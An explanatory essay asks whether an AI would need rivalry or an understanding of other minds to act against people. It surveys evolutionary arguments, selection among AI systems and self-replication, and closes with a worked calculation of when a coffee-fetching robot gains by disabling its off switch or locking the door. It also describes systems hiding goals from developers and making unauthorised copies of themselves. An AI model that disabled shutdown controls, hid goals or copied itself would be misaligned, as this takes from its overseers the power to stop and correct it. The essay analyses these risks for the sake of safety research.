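# Whether a machine would need rivalry or an understanding of other minds to act against people

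## What the question asks

Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy disagree about what a machine would need in order to act against people. Some hold that it would need a wish to win or to rank above someone else. They often add that evolution gave animals this wish, so a machine that did not evolve would lack it. Others hold that a machine can oppose people only if it understands that they exist and have plans. Critics of both views reply that a machine with a goal and enough power over its surroundings can come into conflict with people without ill will, and perhaps without any idea that people have minds.

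If a machine needed rivalry or an understanding of other minds to act against people, one that lacked the required trait would be safe in that respect, and engineers could concentrate on keeping the trait out. If a machine needs neither, engineers learn little about whether it is dangerous from finding no hostility in it. The argument that machines are safe because they lack such a trait has two premises, that the trait is necessary and that machines lack it. Public debate mostly concerns the second, such as whether a chatbot wants anything or understands anyone, but the conclusion depends just as much on the first.

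A negative answer would not show that machines will act against people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophic harm from AI requires neither consciousness nor hostility, but that this does not mean every capable system must seek power or resist its operators.

### Acting against people

Acting against people means pursuing a goal in a way that sets back their interests or overrides their decisions, whether or not anyone intends harm. Overriding a decision counts even when nobody ends up worse off, as when a program keeps running after its operator tells it to stop and the extra work turns out to be useful. A breakdown that involves no goal, such as a bridge collapse, does not count, even if it hurts people.

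Someone pursuing a goal can harm others in several ways. A man who lets down his neighbour's tyres on the morning of her job interview intends the harm. He wants her to miss the interview, and if a friend gives her a lift, he has failed. A contractor who drives piles at six in the morning knows that he will wake the street, but he cares more about the schedule. He accepts the harm as a side effect, and would happily use a silent machine at the same price. A woman who rinses her paintbrushes into a ditch, unaware that it feeds a well further down the lane, does not notice the harm.

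The man who lets down his neighbour's tyres could have either of two motives. He may loathe her and want to see her fail, or he may have applied for the same job, feel nothing about her either way, and do it because her absence improves his chances. He harms her deliberately in both cases, but only the first motive involves wanting to see her beaten.

### Goals, agents and learning

The definition depends on the word "goal", and experts dispute whether machines have goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, listed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones as a risk, and some respondents objected to the wording. One held that the harm comes from human values imprinted on the model. Another counted any harmful action outside human intention as "pursuing a goal", however little its origin resembles that of a human goal. Another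 comment described a system that draws up a checklist for an assigned job, such as moving a database from one language to another, and then pursues an item in a way that conflicts with what the person wanted.

Much of this dispute disappears if "goal" means only the outcome towards which a system's choices steer. An agent is then a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on some goal. Take a delivery robot with two routes to a door. It estimates a 90 per cent chance of arriving by the first and 60 per cent by the second, so it takes the first. Sienicki and Sienicki give the general rule as a comparison of expected values. Let V stand for the average value of the outcomes that may follow a choice, each weighted by its probability. For two actions *a* and *b*, with the same plan to follow afterwards, the agent's criterion favours *a* when

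V(*a*) > V(*b*).

The inequality contains no term for anger or ambition. Satisfying it does not guarantee success, because the probabilities come from the agent's own model of its surroundings, which may be wrong about, for example, whether the first route is flooded. Sienicki and Sienicki take no position on whether any given system is conscious, and argue that their explanation does not require consciousness.

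In everyday technical use, "AI agent" has a narrower meaning. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, AI scientists from several countries use the term for a system that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and affect its environment with little or no human oversight. It might create files, act on the web or hand work to other agents.

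Many such agents run on a language model, a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers) that learns to predict text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how developers build one. Software cuts documents into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training adjusts the network until it predicts each next token well from those before it. Developers then train the network to follow instructions. Human raters label its answers by how closely they match the behaviour the developers want, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more common.

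That last step is reinforcement learning, training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A program learning a video game may begin by pressing buttons at random. When a sequence of presses earns points, training makes those presses more likely the next time. The reward is a number in the training software, and the program need not enjoy it or even aim at it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish what training rewarded, the instruction a user gives, and the objective that best describes what the system does. A cleaning robot might have earned points in training for collecting dust, receive an instruction to tidy the hall, and behave as though it aimed to reach the charger with a full bag. Anyone arguing about the robot's "goal" has to specify which of these they mean.

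Natural selection also strengthens what works, but it has no trainer. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the heritable traits of the successful ones spread. Keller and Eisenmann point out that evolution's objectives are simple, survival and reproduction, yet they gave rise to territorial defence and social bonds. They use the comparison to argue that a network with a simple training objective can have complex processes inside it. The comparison doesn't show which complex traits a network will acquire, because people choose its training text and reward, whereas nobody chose the conditions under which animals evolved.

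Critics often accuse people who fear a hostile machine of anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human mental traits to something without sufficient evidence that it has them. Keller and Eisenmann cite an editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics* that recommended editing anthropomorphic language out of scientific papers, though they think many objections to such language rest on an all-or-nothing picture of cognition. A person can make the error by imagining a resentful robot, but also by concluding that a robot without resentment must be harmless, since that assumes danger has to come from the feelings that make people dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki have this second mistake in mind when they object that talk of desire and resentment makes the danger appear to depend on human-like hostility.

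### A motive, a concept and an ability

Rivalry, as a motive, is wanting to outdo, defeat or rank above another for its own sake. Having the concept of a rival means representing another agent as one whose success is a loss to oneself, with or without any feeling about it. Modelling other agents is the ability to predict what they will do. The three usually occur together in human quarrels, which is probably why people confuse them when they talk about machines, but each can occur alone.

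A tenant applies for a flat and learns that one other person has applied. If he gets it, she will not, so she has the concept of a rival. But she has no wish to outrank him and would be glad to hear that he had found somewhere better. She also knows nothing about him, so she cannot predict what he will do. The concept requires very little computation. A chess program has a version of it in the line of arithmetic that subtracts the opponent's gains from its own score.

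Someone who predicts a person's behavior in order to help them has the ability without the other two. A night nurse who knows which patient will try to get out of bed at three o'clock has a good model of him. She would lose nothing if he gained something, and she isn't competing with him for anything.

The motive is harder to find without the concept, because wanting to beat someone normally involves seeing that person's success as one's own failure. The nearest case is a runner who trains for years to better the time of a champion who died long ago. She wants to outdo him for its own sake, but he can no longer gain anything at her expense, and he has no behaviour left to predict. Among living competitors, the motive probably always comes with the concept, though the concept can occur without the motive, as in the example of the flat.

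The woman with the paintbrushes fouled the well without rivalry, without the concept of a rival and without a thought about anyone else's behaviour. Her case shows that people can damage one another's interests without any of the three. It leaves open whether a machine could do so on a scale that matters, against people who notice and try to stop it.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

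Of the three, the ability to model others has the most developed experimental literature, much of which goes back to a study of a chimpanzee by Premack and Woodruff (1978). They proposed that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states, such as purpose, knowledge or belief, to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because the inferences help predict what others will do.

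The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with long experience of laboratory tests. The researchers showed her four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach some bananas, which hung overhead in one tape and lay outside the bars in another. The trainer froze the last five seconds of the tape, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room so he could not give the answer away. One photograph showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials. She made all three errors on the same problem, in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box before moving it.

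Premack and Woodruff favoured the explanation that Sarah saw what the actor wanted and assumed he knew how to get it. They admitted that the experiment could not rule out two other explanations. She might have completed a familiar sequence of events by association, or put herself in the actor's place and chosen what she would have done.

Any test of this kind has a more general problem. Bloom and German (2000), crediting the philosopher Daniel Dennett among others, explain that an observer can often predict an action from the state of the world alone. If the chocolate is in the basket and somebody is searching for food, an observer can, without considering what she believes, reasonably guess that she will look in the basket.

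The way round this is to arrange a situation in which belief and fact come apart. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner did so for children in 1983, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, used the same method to compare autistic children with others. The best-known version goes as follows:

1. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts her marble in her basket.
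2. Sally leaves the room.
3. While she is away, Anne moves the marble into her own box.
4. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

A child who considers only where the marble is answers "the box". To answer "the basket", the child has to keep track of where Sally thinks the marble is, separately from where it is, and use her belief to predict what she will do. The answer therefore distinguishes a child who tracks Sally's belief from one who tracks only the marble.

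Keller and Eisenmann say that children develop this capacity between the ages of four and six, but the age depends partly on how the test is set up. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, cites an experiment in which three-year-olds did much better, performing much like older children, once the researchers kept the children's own knowledge of the marble's location from interfering. A wrong answer may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a missing concept. A creature may also have only part of the ability. Thirty years after Sarah's tests, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the evidence on chimpanzees and concluded that they understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but found no evidence at that time that they understand false beliefs.

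Theory of mind is only one way of predicting what someone will do. A model of another agent is any internal information that lets a system predict that agent's behavior. A burglar who knows when a shopkeeper locks up and goes home has a model of her, even if he knows nothing about what she believes or wants.

### Necessary for what?

The question of whether acting against people requires an understanding of minds is too coarse, because different actions work by different means. Fouling a well only requires acting on the water, and disabling an off switch only requires acting on the switch. A system could disable the switch having learned only that its task ends when the switch moves. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human intervention can interfere with a system's task even if the system does not represent people as enemies.

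Keller and Eisenmann, drawing on Wimmer and Perner, argue that an agent which sets out to give someone a false belief must understand that others can hold false beliefs. This argument covers only deliberate deception, since a program may have learned in training that a certain sentence gets its requests approved, and so mislead its operator without representing anything about what she thinks. A threat works by changing what someone expects to happen. To deliberately threaten an owner with the loss of her files unless she pays, the agent needs some prediction that she values the files and would pay to keep them. It need not attribute a false belief to her, because the threat can work when what she believes is true.

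A trait can be necessary for lying without being necessary for harm in general. One clear counterexample refutes the claim that every action against people requires a given trait, but not the claim that some particular kind of action does. A machine with no grasp of belief might lie badly, and might lose any prolonged contest with people trying to outwit it, but still be able to drain a reservoir. Anyone who finds a machine's social ignorance reassuring therefore needs to say which of these dangers they think it prevents.

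The first question, about motive, is whether rivalry can arise only through evolution. The next questions are whether goals alone can bring a machine into conflict with people, how much understanding of an opponent a conflict requires, and whether a capable agent must represent people at all. The last questions, about existing systems, are whether language models track what others believe, which human motives and concepts they learn from text, and what the recorded behavior of AI agents shows about motive and understanding.

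## Whether rivalry can arise only through evolution

People who expect machines to lack rivalry usually take their reason from biology. Animals fight over mates, food and rank because ancestors who fought for them left more offspring, and a machine has no such ancestors. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Drives to dominate others are products of natural selection.
2. Natural selection did not produce AI systems.
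3. Nothing else would give AI systems such drives.
4. So AI systems, however capable, will not seek to dominate people.

Defenders of the argument focus mostly on the biology. Few say outright that only evolution could supply the drives, although the conclusion depends on it.

### Intelligence without ambition

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, written for the website Edge, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. He attributes history's despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. In his view, stories of robots overthrowing their makers project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He finds it telling that few of the people who worry about AI imagine it developing along female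 lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) described animals as intelligences that have motives and can act on them. The AI systems of the day, he wrote, had trivial motives at most, unconnected to any overall picture of the world, and could do little beyond jobs such as running a refinery or switching a furnace on and off. He thought people who feared them were imagining "primate dominance dramas". But he also thought engineers could turn such systems into machines "seething with desire, and able to act", though he said it would be insane to do so. He therefore did not believe that only evolution can supply such motives, and his reassurance depended on engineers choosing not to build such machines.

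In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence, like horns, sharp claws and the ability to fly, helps an animal survive but does not create a drive to dominate. They write that animals have both intelligence and a survival instinct because of natural selection. In AI, they argue, the two are "decoupled", so people can apply intelligence to whatever goals they choose.

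Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though competing males occasionally fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Males and females of one species differ greatly in the drive to dominate but presumably little in intelligence, which is good evidence that intelligence alone does not produce the drive. But none of this is evidence that the drive can come only from evolution. Flight, which is on their list of adaptations, evolved in birds, and engineers produced it in aircraft by other means.

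Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, starts with the more basic question of why anything has goals. A ball that is pushed away does nothing to get back, whereas a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. Heylighen (2026) explains in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a living thing must keep rebuilding its own parts out of food, water and energy, or it dies. This self-production is called autopoiesis. Whatever helps it continue is good for the organism and whatever threatens it is bad, and Heylighen takes this distinction to be the origin of value.

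Natural selection then built the distinction into the body. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen calls such a mechanism a vicarious selector, Donald Campbell's term, because it stands in for natural selection by rejecting a bad choice before the animal dies of it. Language models have no self-maintaining process to protect. They produce text for others and take their goals from the user's request, so Heylighen concludes that they have no motive of their own for self-preservation, dominance or competition over resources.

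This is a plausible account of why animals care what happens to them, but it doesn't settle whether a system has to care in order to steer towards an outcome. A chess program steers towards checkmate although nothing happens to it if it loses. Reinforcement learning also produces something like a vicarious selector. After losing reward for a certain kind of answer, a network tends to stop giving it before any human rater has to object, and this preference doesn't depend on a metabolism. Heylighen himself defines values as systematic preferences, and he accepts that language models absorb human values from text.

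### What has changed since 2015

Tooby's claim that AI systems can barely act no longer holds. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* (2026) describes software agents that combine a language model with lasting memory, access to tools and a control loop that decides when and in what order the agent acts. These agents can work through many steps over long periods. One of the best known, OpenClaw, had 240,000 stars by early 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star the projects they like. Tooby contrasted machines with animals, which have motives and can act on them. Engineers have now given machines the ability to act, so his reassurance depends on machines lacking motives.

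Pinker wrote that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", and that the economic motivation needed to duplicate a human mind would probably never materialise. Heylighen agrees with him about dominance, but describes language models whose answers are virtually indistinguishable from those of a person with deep and broad expertise. Faster progress matters because Pinker relied on the slow pace to answer the worry that a machine might pursue one goal, such as getting energy, so effectively that it did so at the expense of others, such as human safety. He replied that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design safeguards, and that they had plenty of time. That reply now needs evidence that the safeguards have kept up. His claim about where human ambition comes from doesn't depend on the pace of AI.

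### Selection without biology

The premise that natural selection did not produce AI systems looks like a plain fact, since engineers build them. But natural selection does not require living things. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out the standard definition, which the biologist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970. Selection occurs wherever three conditions hold:

- **Variation:** the individuals in a population differ.
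- **Differential fitness:** some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.
- **Heredity:** offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that make the difference.

Suppose that companies run a hundred copies of a software agent, and that one copy has a quirk which leads people to copy it 10 per cent more often than the others in every round. The odds of the quirk, meaning the ratio of copies with it to copies without it, begin at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.1 each round. After *n* rounds they are

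1.1ⁿ / 99.

Copies with the quirk become the majority in the 49th round. The arithmetic is the same for bacteria and files, and it does not depend on why the quirk helps. The quirk might make the agent more polite or help it hide its mistakes.

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection because many AI systems exist, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of those that do well. He added that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

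Hendrycks illustrates the mechanism with a story about firms that give their agents goals and limits. A careful firm tells its agent not to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second firm's agent may rarely break the law, but it has more options, so on average it does better. Competitors then copy the second firm or lose ground. Meanwhile, firms cut back on checking what their agents do, because checks cost money and months pass without a problem. Ruthless agents spread even though nobody set out to breed them. They could also spread quickly, because the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and Hendrycks thinks millions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime.

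By "selfish" Hendrycks means pursuing one's own interests with little regard for people. Selfishness in this sense doesn't require a motive of rivalry. An agent that breaks the law when it can get away with it need not want to beat anyone. The rivalry in his account is between firms.

### Breeding and blind selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But they argue that the conditions are minimal, and that a process can meet them while having little in common with evolution in the wild. They take this idea from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in what he calls a Darwinian space. Its dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck. Some cases lie near the edge of the space, such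 as empires, which grow at the expense of others without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves but never mutate.

AI development also differs from standard cases of natural selection. Animals inherit mainly from their parents, whereas AI developers borrow improvements from one another, so lines of descent mix. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, while evolution mostly proceeds by small changes. The source of variation in AI is also unclear. In living cells, variation comes from copying errors, and Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks does not say whether AI variation would come from such errors or from deliberate changes. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, however, counts every new model, whatever its design, as more variation for selection to work on in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*.

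Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people with foresight do the selecting. They compare this with domestication, and dogs are the clearest case. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary in temperament, puppies inherit some of the variation, and breeders let some dogs have more puppies than others. But when dogs attacked people, people killed them or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Selection therefore need not produce selfishness, because the outcome depends on who or what decides which individuals reproduce.

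Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it escapes this control and breeds on its own. AI systems were fully domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because people, rather than competition in the wild, decided which of them to develop, release or discard. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. AI systems undergo it in the broad sense, which covers dog breeding, but his prediction that they will become selfish requires the narrow sense, in which nobody chooses which ones reproduce.

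This exposes a gap in Hendrycks's argument but does not refute his story about the firms. Breeders tend to get what they select for, and a firm that selects for profit may get an agent that evades the law when that is profitable. Boudry and Friederich concede part of this. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill, so they write that "domesticated" should not be "equated with 'safe'". They also compare AI with other risky technologies, such as aviation and nuclear energy, and argue that even ruthless market competition differs from blind selection and need not produce selfish machines.

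An intelligent system might also work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an already selfish system would have this reason to pretend, so the objection assumes the selfishness it should explain. This is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness. But a system could hide any goal, selfish or not, that its developers would remove if they found it. If training produced such a goal by accident, selection for good behaviour would favour the systems that hid it best. Boudry and Friederich leave such cases aside because the cases would not be Darwinian.

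### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels renewed the argument in *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*. They use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as with domestication. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and human control erodes.

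Researchers have already run small ecosystems inside computers. The best known is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. In Tierra, short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and no experimenter picks the winners. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* lists what such systems have produced, including parasites, parasites that live off other parasites, deception and evolutionary arms races. A parasite in Tierra can be a program that lacks the instructions for copying itself and uses a neighbour's instead.

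Blind selection made these programs exploit their neighbours, though they have no wish to outrank anyone, no concept of a competitor, and nothing worth calling intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* cites a similar case from biology, the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. Natural selection can produce dangerous behaviour without the dangerous motive that the evolutionary argument expects it to produce. If AI systems began to evolve blindly, people would have reason to worry long before the systems developed anything resembling ambition.

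Müller and colleagues worry about the breeder scenario too. Thousands of years of breeding livestock for traits like milk yield did not weaken human control over them, because a cow's yield does not affect whether a farmer can keep her in a field. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. Boudry replies that people have selected chess computers for cognitive ability for decades, and that the best of them now far outplay every grandmaster without having become harder to control. The example supports his claim that ability alone does not bring a wish to escape, but it is a weak test of control, because nothing a chess program learns about the board would help it copy a file or persuade an engineer. Developers train language-model agents to write software and talk to people, and those skills could help an agent escape control.

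The two sides also disagree about whether having many independent breeders means losing control. Developers publish some models openly, and anyone can then copy and modify them. Müller and colleagues think that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that nobody ran a central breeding programme for medieval crops or dogs either, and that thousands of breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one selfish type than a single breeder would be. He adds that hobbyists or criminals who select for offensive ability are still breeders, and that the harm comes from their intentions. He is right that this is not blind selection, but the people harmed still face an aggressive machine, as they would with a badly bred guard dog.

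They also read current techniques differently. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the new version on sets of programming problems. Some of the changes improve the agents' ability to write code, and so to modify themselves. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the test problems, and that the test scores largely determine which agents have offspring. Judged by who controls reproduction, Boudry's argument is stronger, since the agents cannot reproduce outside the experiment.

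Boudry sent a short version of his argument to the journal that had published the original paper, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They stress that people can judge increasingly complex systems only by how they behave in tests, which may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which systems made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They say this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution, but would allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario.

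Boudry grants in his rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, that developers select on outward behaviour without fully understanding the design, and observes that dog breeders did the same for millennia. He distinguishes the goals of animals, which are lasting drives tied to a sense of self, from the narrow goals that people program into machines. He writes that a language model that nobody asks anything will sit there until the end of time. This describes a chatbot better than an agent with a control loop, which may need a person to start it but can then keep working unprompted. Working unprompted does not show that such an agent has drives of its own, and Boudry's claim that no existing system has them remains serious.

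Boudry's disagreement with Müller and colleagues is narrower than its tone suggests. He supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, though he expects some to get loose eventually. He also agrees that any imperfect attempt to stamp them out would favour the variants best at evading it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. Müller and colleagues think people should not run the risk of finding out whether he is right.

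### How to tell that people have lost control

Copying alone would not show that people had lost control of selection. Suppose an agent that handles a firm's invoices rents a server and installs itself there. That is a serious security failure, but a single copy is not evolution. If the copy rewrites some of its own instructions and its copies keep the changes, the population has variation and heredity. People have lost control of selection when some variants become more common for reasons nobody chose, such as being harder for administrators to find, and nobody can decide which variants keep copying themselves.

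Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh propose that regulators check for the ingredients before this happens. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), they list five properties to assess:

- whether a system can replicate or start new instances on its own;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- whether it has some mechanism of variation, such as rewriting or merging;
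- what selection pressures act on it;
- what access it has to the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

Rana and Singh count benchmarks and market performance among the selection pressures, so an ordinary product under full human control would have some of these properties. The checklist therefore measures how ready a system is to evolve, while whether it has escaped its breeders still depends on who controls its reproduction. They also want developers to keep lineage records tracing each version's prompts, memories, tools and model merges. If a variant became common, an investigator could use these records to look into whether a person had decided to copy it.

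People could also lose control without any agent escaping. Hendrycks imagines AI systems running the projects that develop new AI systems, with people having less and less influence over the results. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a process would still involve foresight and so would not be blind. That is true, but their reassuring comparison with dogs depended on the breeders being human. If the breeder is an AI system, the traits of the next generation depend on what that system selects for, and people can't use the comparison with dogs to predict whether they will like the result.

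### What else could supply the drive

Even if people kept full control over reproduction, the argument would still depend on the premise that only natural selection could give a machine a drive to dominate. Tooby's remark about engineers and Boudry's about criminals point to one exception, since a person could build or breed the drive on purpose. The drive might also come from two other sources without anyone intending it.

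One possible source other than evolution is that control over people may be useful to a system whose goal has nothing to do with dominance. Staying switched on and having resources help with almost any task, so a capable agent may seek both in order to complete its task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pressed this objection on LeCun in a 2019 exchange. Boudry and Friederich place this line of reasoning outside the scope of their paper, and Boudry elsewhere calls it weak and speculative. The other possible source is the human writing that language models learn from, much of which concerns ambition, envy and revenge. A model might pick up patterns of rivalry from it without having evolved them.

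How much either source threatens the argument depends on what "seek to dominate" means. If it means wanting to rank above others for its own sake, the usefulness of control is no counterexample, because an agent that seizes control to finish a task isn't seeking to dominate. But the conclusion then doesn't rule out a machine taking control of people's affairs for some other reason. If it means trying to gain control over people for any reason, the conclusion would be reassuring, but its defenders would have to show that control is not useful to machines with ordinary goals, which they can't do by pointing to a machine's ancestry. Learned rivalry is a more direct challenge, because a machine that reproduced the motive in its choices would contradict the conclusion on either reading, unless the resemblance turned out to be superficial.

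### Projection in both directions

Critics still often say that fear of AI projects human traits onto machines. *Instrumental succession* (2026) calls much speculation about AI anthropomorphically biased, and says people and machines differ because people evolved while engineers built the machines.

Some reassuring arguments have the same bias. In *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous* (2015), the social psychologist Roy Baumeister argued that computers cannot feel malice and do not care about anything, and that a computer could become a threat only if it acted on its own against its user's wishes. He thought this would take something like free will, which in people serves wants that evolution supplied. People who defy someone's wishes usually do have such wants and make such choices, but Baumeister assumes that a machine could not defy its user in any other way. Eliezer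 Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had warned against that assumption in 2008. He wrote that an AI need not hate or love people to have a use for the atoms they are made of.

Baumeister's own examples of danger are snakes and hired killers. A hired killer usually has nothing against the person he has been paid to shoot.

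## Whether goals alone can bring a machine into conflict with people

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues only because it helps with another, as when a hired killer wants the victim dead in order to collect the fee. People who expect conflict even with machines that have no sense of rivalry mostly base their argument on such goals, because a few of them would help with almost anything a machine might be doing.

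The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that agents with very different final goals would probably share some intermediate ones. Bostrom's list contains staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these because each would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and Bostrom pairs it with the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, or to put the Nike logo on the face of the moon. The agent would get further with either aim if it still existed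 next year, even if it didn't value existing for its own sake.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) retells an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. A machine given the job of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, might turn the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

### Russell's coffee robot

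Zador and LeCun's article on intelligence and dominance started an argument on Facebook in 2019, and the web page *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves it. Stuart Russell answered the article with a toy problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person has some probability, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the robot will necessarily press the button, with no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and called this a simple mathematical observation.

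His toy problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. Anyone can check the claim by filling in some numbers. Here is a milder version, in which the robot disables its off switch and leaves the person alone:

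- Delivery takes 10 steps and pays a reward of 1.
- In every step, a person switches the robot off with probability 0.01.
- Before setting out, the robot can disable the switch. This takes one extra step, during which the same risk applies.

If the robot leaves the switch alone, it has to get through ten risky steps, and its chance of delivering is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. Disabling the switch leaves only one risky step and raises the chance to 0.990, so an agent that maximises expected reward disables it.

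Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so that coffee now counts for more than coffee in an hour. Suppose each step multiplies the value of the reward by a factor γ. The two options are then worth

leave the switch: (0.99 γ)¹⁰

disable the switch: 0.99 γ¹¹

| Discount factor per step | Leave the switch | Disable the switch | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.904 | 0.990 | disable |
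| 0.95 | 0.541 | 0.563 | disable |
| 0.90 | 0.315 | 0.311 | leave |

For a job of *n* steps with a risk *p* per step of being switched off, disabling the switch is better when the discount factor γ is greater than (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. With a factor of 0.95 and a ten-step job, the robot has a reason to disable the switch only if the risk exceeds about 0.0057 per step. If a person reaches for the switch once in five hundred steps, the robot leaves it alone. So Russell's "however small" is right only if disabling the switch doesn't reduce the robot's reward, either because pressing the button takes no time or because a delayed reward is worth as much as an immediate one. Longer jobs give the robot more reason to disable the switch. With a factor of 0.90 and a risk of 0.01, it leaves the switch alone on a ten-step job but disables it on a twelve-step one.

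Russell's claim needs that correction, but he was right about motive. The calculation represents the person only as a 0.01 chance of shutdown at each step. The robot has no information about what she believes or why she might press the switch, and it gains nothing from her loss. If the risk came instead from a loose plug that fell out of the wall once in a hundred steps, the same calculation would favour taping the plug in place. Taping the plug would be ordinary maintenance, but disabling a switch that a person might want to use is acting against her, because it overrides her decision.

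### Safeguards in the objective

LeCun first replied that the robot's interest in self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee, and that people can then turn it off. This is true, and in the example the interest disappears even earlier, since at a discount factor of 0.95 a robot with six steps or fewer to go gains nothing by disabling the switch. But people may need the switch while the robot is working, for instance when it is about to run over the cat. And a robot with a standing order to keep bringing coffee never finishes its job.

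His main reply was that nobody competent would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguard terms. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, agreed that it would be odd to build a robot that could kill people without also making it value a person's life above coffee. In the example, a small penalty for disabling the switch is enough of a safeguard. At a discount factor of 0.95, disabling the switch is worth only about 0.022 more than leaving it, so any larger penalty, applied at the start, removes the incentive. Without discounting, the penalty has to exceed 0.086. A designer could set it at 1, which is enough in both cases.

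The penalty fails if the robot has another way to the same result. Suppose the penalty applies only to tampering with the switch, and the robot can use its extra step to lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch. Locking the door is worth 0.563, as tampering was before the penalty, and carries no penalty itself. The designer can penalise locking the door too, but has to think of every such route before the robot finds it. Richard Mallah made this point in the exchange, saying that there are too many caveats to add each one explicitly. He also said that firms have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

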